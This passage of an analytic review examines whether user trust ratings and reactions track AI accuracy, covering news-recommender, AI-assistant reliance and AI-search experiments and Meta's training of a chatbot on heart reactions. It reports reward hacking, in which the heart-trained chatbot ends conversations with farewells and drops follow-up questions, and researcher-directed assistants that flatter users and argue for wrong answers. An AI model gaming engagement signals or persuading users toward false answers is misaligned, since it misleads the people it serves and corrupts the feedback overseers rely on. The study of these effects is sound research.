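| Four medium, one low | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5 | 2 |
| Three medium, one low, one high | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5 | 2 |
| All low | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |

Heuer and Breiter compared each pair of set types with the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether ratings in one group tend to be higher than those in the other. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the type of set had no effect on the ratings.

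| Comparison | p |
|---|---|
| All medium and all low | .001 |
| Four medium, one low and all low | .002 |
| All medium and three medium, one low, one high | .020 |
| Three medium, one low, one high and all low | .025 |
| Four medium, one low and three medium, one low, one high | .062 |
| All medium and four medium, one low | .249 |

Students clearly scored all-medium sets higher than all-low ones, though the scores overlapped considerably, and many students gave an all-low set a 6 or more. But the difference between an all-medium set and one with a single low story was not statistically significant. Heuer and Breiter conclude that users can tell good output from bad but do not account for one fake story among four trustworthy ones. The finding surprised them because the students had a technical background and had just heard a warning about fake news. They suggest that a fake story may benefit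 from appearing alongside trustworthy ones. They advise developers to find out how well users can give feedback before training a system on it.

### Too few ratings to detect one bad story

The comparison between all-medium sets and those with one low story used only 19 ratings of the first and 36 of the second. If students average the five stories, replacing a 5 with a 2 lowers the score by 3/5, or 0.6 points. Detecting so small a drop takes many more ratings. The number of raters needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop δ at the usual 5 percent significance level is about

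n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD / δ)²,

where SD is the standard deviation of the scores. The table assumes an SD of 2.5, which is plausible for scores spread over most of an 11-point scale.

| Change to the set | Drop in score | Raters needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| A story rated 2 replaces one rated 5 | 0.6 | 270 |
| A story rated 2 replaces one rated 8 | 1.2 | 70 |
| Five low stories replace five medium ones (measured gap in medians) | 2.0 | 25 |

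With 19 ratings in one group and 36 in the other, the experiment had about a 14 percent chance of detecting a drop of 0.6 points. It could reliably detect only a drop of about 2 points, which is as large as the gap between the medians for all-medium and all-low sets, so one low story would have had to lower the rating as much as five did.

The ratings are close to what averaging predicts. Pairing every rating of an all-medium set with every rating of a set with one low story gives 19 × 36 = 684 pairs. The published test statistic, U = 303.5, implies that the all-medium set scored higher in about 56 percent of these pairs, counting ties as half and taking the direction from the medians. If the low story lowered the set's rating by 0.6 points, as averaging predicts, the expected figure would be about 57 percent. The experiment therefore can't distinguish students who overlooked the low story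 from students who noticed it and lowered their rating of the set by a fifth of the difference between a medium story and a low one.

The p-value of .249 also matches a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about .50, which is weaker evidence for a difference but not evidence that there is none. Assuming an observed drop of half a point, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a rise of 0.9 points to a drop of 1.9.

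Having each student score both kinds of set would have made the test more sensitive. Some people give high scores to everything, and the 2018 study found that students' answers to questionnaires on trust in other people predicted their average rating of news stories. Comparing two scores from the same person removes much of this variation. If the two scores had a correlation of 0.5, detecting the 0.6-point drop would take about 140 people, instead of about 540 split between two separate groups. The groups were supposed to be separate, but three of the four types of set received 110 ratings from 82 students, so some students must have scored more than one set. The Mann-Whitney test treats these ratings as independent.

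The practical advice holds despite these objections. Even if every student noticed the low story and averaged correctly, a set containing a low story would still score higher than an all-medium set in about 43 percent of pairs. If both kinds of set were equally common, a single score would provide only about 0.01 bits of information about which kind had been rated. Thousands of scores could reveal the difference between two recommenders, but a system that adjusted itself after each score would mostly be responding to noise.

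### The set with one highly trusted story

The set with three medium stories, one low and one high is the hardest to explain. It had a high story in place of one of the medium stories in the set with four medium and one low, which should raise the average from 4.4 to 5.0. But its median score was 3.0, the same as for sets in which every story was low, while the set with four medium stories had a median of 4.5. Scoring by the worst story, as some MovieLens users seemed to do when rating sets of films, would explain the 3.0 but not the difference between the two sets, because each had one low story.

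Contrast may explain this result. A highly trusted story might make a dubious one beside it more noticeable, or students might distrust a system whose recommendations vary so much in quality. Either explanation would count against the idea that bad stories benefit from appearing with good ones, since here the bad story appeared with the best ones and the set scored worse. The particular stories in these sets may also have been unpopular for some other reason.

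It could also be due to chance, because six tests at the 5 percent level have roughly a one in four probability of producing at least one false positive when there are no real differences. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives .05/6, or about .008. Only the two comparisons at the top of the table meet that threshold, and both are between all-low sets and better ones. The two mixed sets did not differ significantly from each other even without a correction.

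This weakens Heuer and Breiter's argument that spotting one bad story among five was not too hard. Their evidence is that students distinguished the set with one low and one high story from the uniform sets, but those two differences (p = .020 and p = .025) are not significant after the correction.

A score also can't show whether a student noticed the fabricated story. The instructions didn't specify how much one fabrication should lower a set's score. A student who spotted it might give an 8 because the other four stories were fine, or a 0 because a system that recommends fabrications can't be trusted. If students had also pointed to the story they trusted least, the researchers could have distinguished between students missing the fabrication and students scoring it differently.

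### What counted as a bad story

Heuer and Breiter defined a story's quality by how much other students trusted it. They had no independent record of which stories deserved trust, so a "low" story was one that students distrusted, whether or not it was fabricated. One of the fake news blogs had a median rating of 4, the same as the public broadcaster, so some of its stories may have counted as medium, and the all-medium sets may already have contained fabrications. The media researchers' rankings do not settle this because the researchers judged the names of the sources, not the stories.

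Readers' trust can also depend on features that have little to do with truth. In *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025), clickbait headlines and toxic language lowered trust in single news articles, while quotations from experts raised it whether or not the article was accurate. A fabricated story that quotes a professor could therefore get a fairly high median trust rating from a class of students. A list containing that story would then count as trustworthy, even though the recommender needed to detect such lists.

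The medians also have sampling error. The public broadcaster's single post had 25 ratings, and one tabloid's ten posts had 258 in total, so a story's median often came from about 25 people. With a standard deviation of 2.5, such a median has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Some stories just below the cut-off between low and medium would have been above it with a different group of students. This makes the sets less distinct and a real effect harder to detect.

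Finally, the "trustworthy" sets consisted of stories rated 4 to 6, around the neutral point of the scale. Only 18 percent of the ratings in the first phase were 7 or higher, so there were too few highly trusted stories to build sets of four high and one low. Combining four reports from sources that readers strongly trust with one fabrication would better test whether a bad story can go unnoticed among good ones. It would also need fewer raters, because the expected drop in ratings is twice as large.

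### Other evidence on mixed sets

Research on search engines gives some reason to think that users do take individual bad items into account. In *Effects of position and number of relevant documents retrieved on users' evaluations*, Kelly, Fu and Shah (2010) ran three laboratory studies in which a total of 81 people evaluated a search system based on manipulated lists of ten results. When they varied the number of relevant results, evaluations rose roughly linearly with it, so each irrelevant result lowered the evaluation by about the same amount, as averaging would predict.

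When the researchers kept five relevant and five irrelevant results and changed only their order, evaluations depended on where the relevant results appeared, though less than on how many relevant results there were. If this holds for news, a fabricated story at the top of a list would lower the score more than one at the bottom. Showing stories in random order, as Heuer and Breiter did, prevents the order from favoring one type of set but adds variation to the scores.

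People in a music experiment also distinguished more accurate sets of recommendations from less accurate ones. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) had 30 people use three systems that predicted whether they would like or dislike the next song. The systems were right 80, 50 or 20 percent of the time, judged by the listeners' earlier ratings of the songs. After every ten songs, listeners rated their trust in the system from 1 to 9. On average, they trusted the 80 percent system more than the 50 percent system, and the 50 percent system more than the 20 percent system. Both differences were statistically significant.

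The task in the music experiment was easier than in the news experiment in two ways. Two systems 30 percentage points apart differ by three wrong predictions in ten, while Heuer and Breiter changed one story in five. Listeners also knew within seconds whether they liked a song. Someone searching for a train timetable can see that a result is about something else, but a reader can't see from a headline that a quotation is invented. The search and music results therefore suggest that people can combine several judgments into one score when they can make each judgment correctly, but don't show that they can do so when errors are hard to spot.

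The music ratings also illustrate how trust can differ from usefulness. If likes and dislikes are equally common, a system that is wrong 80 percent of the time is as informative as one that is right 80 percent of the time, because a listener can reverse its predictions. A system that is right 50 percent of the time provides no information. A learning model that Cheung and colleagues applied to the sessions implied that listeners had learned to expect less enjoyment when the worst system predicted that they would like a song. But they still trusted it less than the 50 percent system, so a developer who kept the more trusted of the two would keep the less informative one.

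### When users see the system's own rating

Heuer and Breiter support their use of trust ratings partly by citing *Is Seeing Believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003), a study of film recommendations. It found that people rate fairly consistently across different scales and can detect systems that manipulate their predictions. But it also found that users' ratings moved toward the prediction the system displayed, whether or not that prediction was accurate. People can thus sense that a system is unreliable and still give distorted ratings of particular items.

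Later experiments measured this effect. Raising or lowering the displayed prediction by one star on a five-star scale moves users' ratings by about 0.35 stars in the same direction, according to *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, a review by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022). This happens with films, television shows, songs and jokes, even when people rate something they have just watched or heard. In an experiment where people named their own price for songs, one extra star in the displayed prediction raised what they would pay by almost 20 percent, even though they had to listen to a sample first.

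A system that checks its predictions against such ratings will underestimate its errors. Suppose a user would give a film 3 stars, but the recommender displays a prediction of 4. The user then gives the film 3.35 stars on average, so the recommender records an error of 0.65 stars instead of 1.

Researchers tested seven ways of displaying predicted ratings. All of them biased users' own ratings, though graphical displays did so less when users answered with numbers. Lists of top recommendations shown without ratings had no detectable effect on what users said they liked. Heuer and Breiter's sets showed no predicted trust score, so this bias probably did not affect their results much, although students did see how many likes each post had. A news recommender that labeled a list "9 out of 10 for trust" before asking for a score would probably get higher scores for the same five stories.

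## Whether trust ratings follow accuracy

Developers who use trust ratings to compare two systems assume that people trust the more accurate system more. The listeners in the music experiment did trust the more accurate system more, but they knew within seconds whether a prediction was right. Users of an AI assistant often ask about things they don't know, and may never find out whether the answer was correct.

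### How researchers measure trust

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask a single question, as Heuer and Breiter did with a scale from 0 to 10. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, used the same scale but repeated the question after every decision to see how trust changed. They asked how much people trusted the AI to help with the task in general. Other researchers ask how confident people are in one particular answer. The results can differ because someone may trust a system overall and still doubt what it just told them.

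Questionnaires combine several questions. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, asked people how far they agreed that a search result was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. They checked that the five answers belonged together with Cronbach's alpha, which for k questions with an average correlation of r is roughly

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The questions had an alpha above 0.87, which corresponds to an average correlation between them of at least 0.57. They therefore measure much the same attitude, and together they do so with less random error than any one of them. But a high alpha isn't evidence that the attitude follows accuracy, because a reader taken in by a fabricated story would probably call it accurate, believable and trustworthy, and those consistent answers would raise alpha.

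Researchers can also observe behavior. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call this "demonstrated" trust, as opposed to the "perceived" trust that people report. In most of the 22 studies they reviewed, people answered a question, saw the AI's answer, and then answered again. Srinivasan and Thomason used the same procedure and calculated three measures from the cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed:

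- The switch rate is how often people changed to the AI's answer.
- Over-reliance is how often they changed to it when it was wrong.
- Under-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when the AI was right.

Someone who always switches has 100 percent over-reliance and no under-reliance, and someone who never switches has the reverse. Someone who decides by coin flip has 50 percent of each. The two rates add up to 100 percent in all three cases, and the total is lower only if people accept right advice more often than wrong advice. The Rogan-Gladen correction places the same condition on ratings (s + t must be greater than 1). Raees and Papangelis use "appropriate reliance" to mean telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference, and argue that neither trust nor the switch rate measures it.

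How much people trust an assistant can differ from how much they rely on it. Someone who already knows the answer doesn't need the assistant, even if they trust it, and someone who has no idea may follow its advice despite distrusting it. Raees and Papangelis add that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without having assessed its advice.

### When users learn the right answers

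*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people rely less on an assistant that keeps giving wrong advice. In the first three experiments, students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an assistant based on GPT-4.5. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched to its answer.

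Some students saw the right answer after each conversation and others did not. The table shows how many switched in the fifth conversation, grouped by the assistant's record in the first four.

| | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, answers shown | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, answers not shown | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, answers shown | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
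| Experiment 3, answers not shown | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

Students who saw the right answers relied more on the assistant with the better record. Among those who did not see them, the difference in reliance between the assistants, 38 versus 48 percent, was not statistically significant. Experiment 3 is the stronger test because it randomly assigned students to see the answers or not, whereas Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times.

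Fewer students switched in Experiment 3 because the fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence. In the first two experiments, it was one they were unsure about. The assistant in Experiment 3 therefore always argued for a wrong answer in the last conversation, so everyone who switched gave up a right one. The 67 percent who followed the previously accurate assistant had learned correctly from its record, but following it led them to a wrong answer.

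Trust seems to start high and fall when people see errors. Experiment 4 used GPT-5 and adults recruited online, all of whom saw the right answers. In the first conversation, before the assistant had a track record, it persuaded 83 percent of the people it disagreed with. By the last conversation, the figure was 90 percent for an assistant that had always been right and 55 percent for one that had been right half the time.

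Students could sometimes recognize wrong advice without seeing the answers. Among students it disagreed with in the first four conversations of Experiment 3, the assistant changed the minds of 81 percent when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong. Yet students who had resisted its wrong arguments were no less likely to follow it in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

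This ability depended on how confident people were in their initial answer. In a pooled analysis of all four experiments, right arguments were about 17 percentage points more persuasive than wrong ones among people who were 90 percent confident, but only about 1 point more persuasive among those who were 50 percent confident. A developer may therefore learn more from whether knowledgeable users accept a particular answer than from how much they trust the assistant overall.

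Participants in these experiments had five short conversations in one sitting and earned nothing extra for being right. People might check more carefully when a mistake has consequences for them. The assistant was also trying to persuade participants, whereas ordinary errors may come with weaker arguments.

### What the trust ratings detected

After the last conversation, students rated the assistant from 1 to 7. Two of the questions were how often it had said something wrong and how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation.

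| | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often wrong, answers shown | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| How often wrong, answers not shown | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Would follow its advice, answers shown | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Would follow its advice, answers not shown | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

In Experiments 1 and 2, students who did not have the answers still noticed that some assistants were wrong more often than others. Their ratings were more sensitive to quality than their behavior was, since they followed all three assistants about equally often. But they gave the same average ratings to an assistant that was never right and one that was right half the time, so a developer who relied on these ratings would see no improvement when accuracy rose from 0 to 50 percent.

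The difference in willingness to follow the advice (4.5 compared with 3.9) was not statistically significant, but the experiment may have been too small to detect it. If such ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, reliably detecting a difference of 0.6 points takes about 100 people per group. Experiment 2 had 50 people with the accurate assistant and 35 with the one that was always wrong.

Experiment 3 only partly confirmed that students notice quality without seeing the answers. Those who had talked with the inaccurate assistant rated it as less persuasive and more likely to be deceiving them on purpose. But their estimates of how often it was wrong differed between the assistants only when they had seen the answers. When students received a one-line hint instead of a conversation, their ratings did not differ significantly on any question unless they saw the answers. Ratings therefore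 reflect accuracy only weakly, and may do so on one question but not another.

Trust and reliance also differed when students did see the answers. In Experiment 1, students rated the assistant that was always wrong at only 2.5 for whether they would follow its advice, yet 61 percent had just followed it. They had been unsure of the answer, and they saw the answer to one more question before giving the rating.

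### When users can see the errors themselves

When people can judge a model's output themselves, their trust ratings can follow its accuracy even if no one shows them the correct answers. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, in *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), had crowd workers review 20 emails that a model had labeled as being about hockey or baseball. The model was about 75 percent accurate in one experiment and about 95 percent accurate in another. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether they would trust the model to sort their boss's emails. The average rating was 4.1 for the less accurate model and 5.1 for the more accurate one.

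Smith-Renner and colleagues did not test this difference directly, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. With about 180 people in each experiment and standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.5, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.7 to 1.3 points. The participants also knew the subject. When the researchers asked them for the right label, 91 to 92 percent of their answers were correct, 1 percent were wrong, and the rest were "not sure."

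Single ratings were still unreliable. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a random user of the better model would rate it higher than a random user of the weaker model would rate theirs only about 67 percent of the time. Averages of about 40 ratings per model would reliably detect the difference.

Smaller improvements are much harder to detect. The weaker model made five mistakes in the 20 emails and the better one made two, so a 15-percentage-point difference in visible accuracy went with a one-point difference in trust. If trust rises in proportion to accuracy, an improvement of 2 percentage points would raise it by about 0.13 points, and detecting that would take about 2,300 ratings per version. An interface change that lowered trust by the same amount could hide the improvement.

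### How giving feedback changes the rating

Asking users for corrections can change how much they trust the system. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 crowd workers three rounds of 30 photographs. The researchers had placed boxes by hand to mark human faces, but presented them as a program's output. One group only judged whether each result was right. The other also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, believing the program would learn from these corrections between rounds.

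People who corrected the boxes gave lower estimates of the program's accuracy. They also trusted it less, as measured by their agreement with three statements, such as "The system performs reliably." This difference accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in the trust scores. The researchers think this happened because correcting a mistake takes longer than noticing it, which makes the mistake easier to remember.

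Accuracy rose from 70 to 90 percent over the three rounds for some participants, fell from 90 to 70 percent for others, and stayed at 80 percent for the rest. These differences had no detectable effect on trust. But this is weak evidence that trust doesn't depend on accuracy, because everyone saw 18 mistakes in 90 photographs and only the timing of the mistakes differed. Participants noticed whether the program was getting better or worse, but they may have based their trust on its overall accuracy.

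Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, tested whether the cause was making corrections or believing that the program learned from them. They kept accuracy at 80 percent and added one group that made corrections without expecting the program to learn and another that expected it to learn without making corrections. They conclude that corrections lowered trust in this task, but their results support this only weakly. Neither making corrections nor expecting the program to learn had a significant effect on trust. The effect of corrections on perceived accuracy was borderline (p = .050), and they report it as not significant. People who made corrections did have a more negative view of how the program had changed over time. The analysis also reused the 2020 data for two of its four groups, so it is not an independent replication.

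In two further experiments, participants reviewed textbook passages that a program had classified as history or computer science. The program showed the five words that contributed most to each decision. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the label and rated the words, and others also chose better words. The kind of feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy in either experiment.

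Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that making corrections reduces users' trust when a task has one right answer, such as whether a face is in the box, because the corrections draw attention to mistakes. They suggest that trust does not fall when the task involves judgment, such as choosing the five most important words, because users then feel that they are teaching the program to think as they do. But the tasks also differed in other ways; for example, only the text program explained its decisions. Testing their suggestion would require an experiment that varied only how subjective the task was.

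True accuracy was 80 percent in every round, but perceived accuracy fell between the first and last rounds of the photograph task and rose in both text experiments. Changing the order of the passages did not remove the rise. A developer who compared users' early and late ratings could therefore mistake a change in perception for a change in the system's accuracy. Comparing two groups who have used their systems for the same length of time would avoid this problem if opinions of both systems drift in the same way.

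In Smith-Renner and colleagues' experiment with the weaker email model, people who corrected labels or suggested important words trusted the model more than people who gave no feedback. With the better model, feedback had no clear effect on trust overall, but asking people for important words without explaining the model's predictions lowered trust.

Expectations may explain part of the increase in trust, because a trust rating is partly a prediction. Compared with people who had given no feedback, those who had suggested words to the weaker model thought it was less accurate but expected it to improve more. Their higher trust would make sense if they were thinking of the model they expected to have later. Even among people who gave no feedback, 47 percent expected the weaker model to improve, and some thought it would learn from its mistakes by itself.

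### Cues that raise trust without raising accuracy

In an experiment on AI search, Li and Aral showed 4,927 US adults results for nine searches, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. All the text came from Google's AI Overviews, but some participants saw it presented as the work of AI and others as ordinary search results. People trusted it less when they thought AI had written it. The text was identical, so accuracy can't explain the difference in trust.

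The researchers also varied what appeared around the AI answers:

- Reference links raised trust, and they did so equally whether the links were valid or were broken or invented.
- Highlighting that showed how confident the AI was in each passage lowered trust, whether its confidence was high or low.
- A message that most users had found the answer helpful raised trust, and a message that few had done so lowered it. Li and Aral chose these percentages at random, so they carried no information about the answer.

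A company that chose its design by trust ratings would add links without needing to check them, and remove the highlighting that marks where readers should be careful. It might also show users only favorable ratings from other users. Those would influence later users' ratings, which would no longer be independent evidence.

Persuasive language may work in a similar way. In Jones and colleagues' conversations, people were more likely to adopt the assistant's answer when its first message flattered them. This is only a correlation, since the researchers did not assign flattery at random.

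Average trust also depends on who gives the ratings. Li and Aral found higher trust in AI search among people with college degrees, people who had worked in technology, frequent users of AI, and Republicans. If a new version attracts a larger share of experienced users, its trust rating could rise even if its answers are no better. Randomly assigning users to versions prevents this, but links and flattery can still affect the ratings because they are part of the version itself.

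### Adapting an assistant to reported trust

A trust rating can be useful even if it doesn't follow accuracy, because it helps predict what the user will do next. Srinivasan and Thomason had people make 30 decisions with a simulated AI adviser that showed an answer and a confidence level. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms. After each decision, participants saw the right answer and rated their trust in the adviser.

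Trust made doctors more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise.

Across the three settings, the correlation between trust and the switch rate was between 0.80 and 0.95. These correlations use averages for each trust level, which hide most of the variation between decisions, so a single rating would predict a single decision much less well. Trust may also not be the only cause of switching, since doctors who are less sure of their own judgment might both report more trust and accept more advice. The diagnosis results came from only 20 doctors.

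The researchers then changed the AI's behavior based on the last trust rating. If trust was 4 or lower, the AI added a short explanation supporting its answer. If trust was above 8, it added one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. The table shows the range of results across the three settings, counting only moments when trust was low or high enough to trigger a change. Inappropriate reliance is the sum of over-reliance and under-reliance.

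| What the AI added | Inappropriate reliance | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting reasons when trust was low | 9 to 38% lower | 10 to 19% higher |
| Opposing reasons when trust was high | 19 to 36% lower | 8 to 20% higher |

The supporting reasons helped most when laypeople used an AI that overstated its confidence. Explanations were less useful when the AI always showed them, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors' decisions less accurate. A simpler change, making people wait ten seconds before deciding, reduced over-reliance when their trust was high. Showing a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low.

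The researchers repeated the science task with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and 30 people in each group. At moments of low or high trust, adapting the explanations raised the accuracy of people's decisions from 58 to 68 percent and reduced inappropriate reliance from 84 to 68 percent. The gap between how often people accepted right and wrong advice equals 100 percent minus inappropriate reliance, so it roughly doubled, from 16 to 32 percentage points, which means people distinguished better between the two.

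The benefit depends on the adviser being reasonably good. Suppose a supporting explanation makes distrustful users 20 percentage points more likely to accept right advice and 10 points more likely to accept wrong advice. If the AI is right in a share q of its disagreements with users, and the users are right in the rest, the explanation improves their decisions only when 20q is greater than 10(1 − q), which means q must be above 1/3. Below that, distrust is justified and the explanation makes decisions worse. Srinivasan and Thomason used simulated advisers that were right 64 or 71 percent of the time overall. They also warn that companies could use information about users' trust to manipulate them.

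Participants saw the right answer after every decision, which helped them correct their trust. Most users of a chatbot or news recommender don't have this help. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, trust was a poor guide to the assistant's record when people didn't see the answers, so the same rules could encourage people to accept an assistant they had good reason to doubt.

An assistant would also have to keep asking for ratings, because Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer trust well from the history of the interaction. One of their methods keeps a running score τ, which starts at 0 and changes after each decision:

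τ_new = r × (2a − 1) + (1 − r) × τ_old

Here a is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and r controls how much the latest result counts. If r is 0.2, two right answers raise the score to 0.36, and a wrong one then lowers it to 0.09.

This score correlated at 0.43 with reported trust, so the AI's record accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in trust, even though participants had seen every right answer. Some of the remaining variation may come from people using the scale differently. The best of the five methods, a regression model, reached a correlation of 0.51. None had an F1 above 0.50 for identifying moments of high or low trust, so an assistant that relied on them would often give its extra explanations at the wrong time.

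## Thumbs and reactions as training signals in deployed chatbots

Companies collect quick, optional reactions to chatbot messages, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart, because few people would rate their trust in a chatbot after every answer. Meta and OpenAI have both used such reactions to train chatbots with millions of users, and have published accounts of the results.

### Choosing a reaction to learn from

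Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how a version of the Meta AI chatbot was trained to attract more heart reactions. They wanted a reaction that was common enough to learn from, easy to read as positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. They checked the link with satisfaction by comparing users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active in the second week.

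Users whose first-day rate of heart reactions was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of staying. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5 percent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 percent lower odds. These differences are modest. If 30 percent of users normally stay, 8 percent higher odds means that 31.6 percent do. The comparison adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but it can't show that better answers brought them back, because enthusiastic people may both give more hearts and return more often.

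Han and colleagues chose heart reactions as a training signal, although only about 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages received one. People gave hearts mostly during friendly chats, when asking for recommendations, and when writing something personal, often to end a conversation warmly.

### Predicting hearts

The next step was a reward model, called P[Love], that predicts whether a message will get a heart. Han and colleagues collected a million messages, each with up to ten turns of the conversation before it. They labeled a message 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't, and included enough hearts to make up 10 percent of the set. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to minimize the average of

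−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is the label and p is the predicted probability of a heart. The zeros are weak labels, since users leave no heart on many messages that they like.

Reward models usually learn from two responses to the same prompt, but hearts come from separate conversations. To see how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired responses, randomly discarded one response from each pair, and labeled the other good or bad. A reward model trained on these single responses was only 3 percent less accurate at picking the preferred response than one trained on pairs. Real reactions are harder to learn from than these labels, because every prompt in the test was equally likely to get a good or bad label, whereas hearts are much more common in some kinds of conversation than in others.

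On 5,000 later conversations, P[Love] had an 85 percent chance of scoring a random message with a heart above a random message without one. This is too weak to identify which individual messages got a heart. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that flags half the messages with hearts also flags about 7 percent of the others. Out of 100,000 messages, it would flag 50 that got a heart and about 7,100 that didn't.

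### Ranking versions of a chatbot

P[Love] was much better at predicting averages. Han and colleagues had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and calculated each version's average P[Love] score. They compared these averages with the change in the rate of heart reactions when randomly chosen users talked to each version in a live test. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is a strong correlation.

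The 0.95 measures how well predicted hearts agree with later hearts, not whether the answers were correct. Hearts, like approval, can increase while accuracy falls, and P[Love] could still predict the increase perfectly. Han and colleagues found that P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and they expected it to improve only tone and style.

Within that limit, there is a good case for using reactions to compare versions. They cost almost nothing to collect and come from people with requests of their own, while paid annotators follow a company's guidelines and may value different things. Their rarity matters less for a popular service. If messages are independent, detecting a 28 percent rise in hearts takes about 230,000 messages per version, and a 10 percent rise takes about 1.6 million. P[Love] can predict hearts before any user has seen the new version. Han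 and colleagues suggest holding back a version predicted to get fewer hearts, but only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety, because P[Love] mostly captures a positive tone.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues then used P[Love] as a reward to further train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They combined three reward models, each with its own prompts: helpfulness and safety models trained on expert annotators' comparisons, and P[Love], trained on hearts. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four responses, the reward model for that prompt picked the best, and training made similar responses more likely. Training also penalized large departures from the original Llama model.

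They trained three versions, always with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
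| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The smaller increase is uncertain because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from under 1 percent to almost 19 percent, and the calculation treats every message as independent even though one user can leave several hearts. The larger increase is very unlikely to be due to chance.

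Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4 and 16 percent, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary and only differences between scores are meaningful. The helpfulness model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, under which a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 56 percent of the time, and a gap of 0.07 means about 52 percent. The loss of helpfulness was therefore real but moderate, at least as this reward model measures it.

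The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and the one with the higher weight on hearts sometimes tried to end conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. Han and colleagues quote "Bye! Sending Love!" as a typical closing.

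This is reward hacking, and it came from the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. People give hearts when a pleasant conversation ends, so P[Love] learned to score endings highly, and the chatbot learned to produce them. However, the farewells explain little of the 28 percent gain in hearts. Even if adding "bye" doubled a message's chance of a heart, raising the share of messages containing it from 0.72 to 2.8 percent would increase hearts by only about 2 percent. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone, which is harder to classify because friendliness may be a real improvement for someone who is having a bad day but doesn't improve a false answer.

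P[Love] also gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely react warmly when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias. To address the farewells, they propose rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. A goodbye would then earn a reward at the end of a conversation but not in reply to a greeting.

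### Why thumbs mislead a reward model

In *CharacterFlywheel*, another team at Meta (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict five user signals: a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a heart, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. Ranking the versions by predicted thumbs-up and continuation gave much the same order as the team's main reward model, which supports using reactions to compare versions. But the team concluded that these predictive models are unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, and gave four reasons.

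Delayed feedback is one problem with these ratings. Suppose a user asks for help planning a trip, the chatbot asks about the budget, and the user gives a thumbs-up to the itinerary that follows. The question improved the itinerary, but the rating is credited only to the itinerary. A model trained on these ratings learns to give long answers instead of asking clarifying questions. Han and colleagues' chatbot may have stopped asking follow-up questions for a related reason, since users also tend to give hearts at the end.

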